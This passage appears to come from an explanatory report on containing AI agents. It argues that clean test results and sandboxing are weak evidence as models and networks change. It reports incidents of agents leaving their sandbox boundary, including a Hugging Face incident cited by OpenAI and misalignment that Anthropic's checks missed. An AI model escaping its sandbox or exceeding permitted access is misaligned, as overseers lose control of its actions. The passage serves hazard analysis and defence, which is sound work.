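A developer with enough computing power might be able to run a large number of tests, and OpenAI has reserved some computing power for continuous testing. But the calculation assumes that the test agents are as capable as the agents they stand in for, and that the environment doesn't change. Developers keep training more capable models, and OpenAI warns that an unrelated change or a human error can open a gap in a network that was secure the week before. Clean results from last month may be weak evidence of how a new model would behave on a network that engineers have since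 altered.

Engineers can partly make up for this with evidence about how the barriers work. If a machine has no network hardware, they don't need six million trials to show that it can't send an email. Each connection the work requires weakens this evidence, because the argument then depends on software behaving as its designers intended.

Evidence that a model is not disposed to leave its boundary would also help, but it is hard to get. Anthropic acknowledged in a later assessment of its incidents that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that directly target this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking challenge with no permitted solution.

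OpenAI concluded in its November statement that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. A hazard analyst should therefore plan for the agent leaving the sandbox, even after the developer has taken every reasonable step to prevent it.
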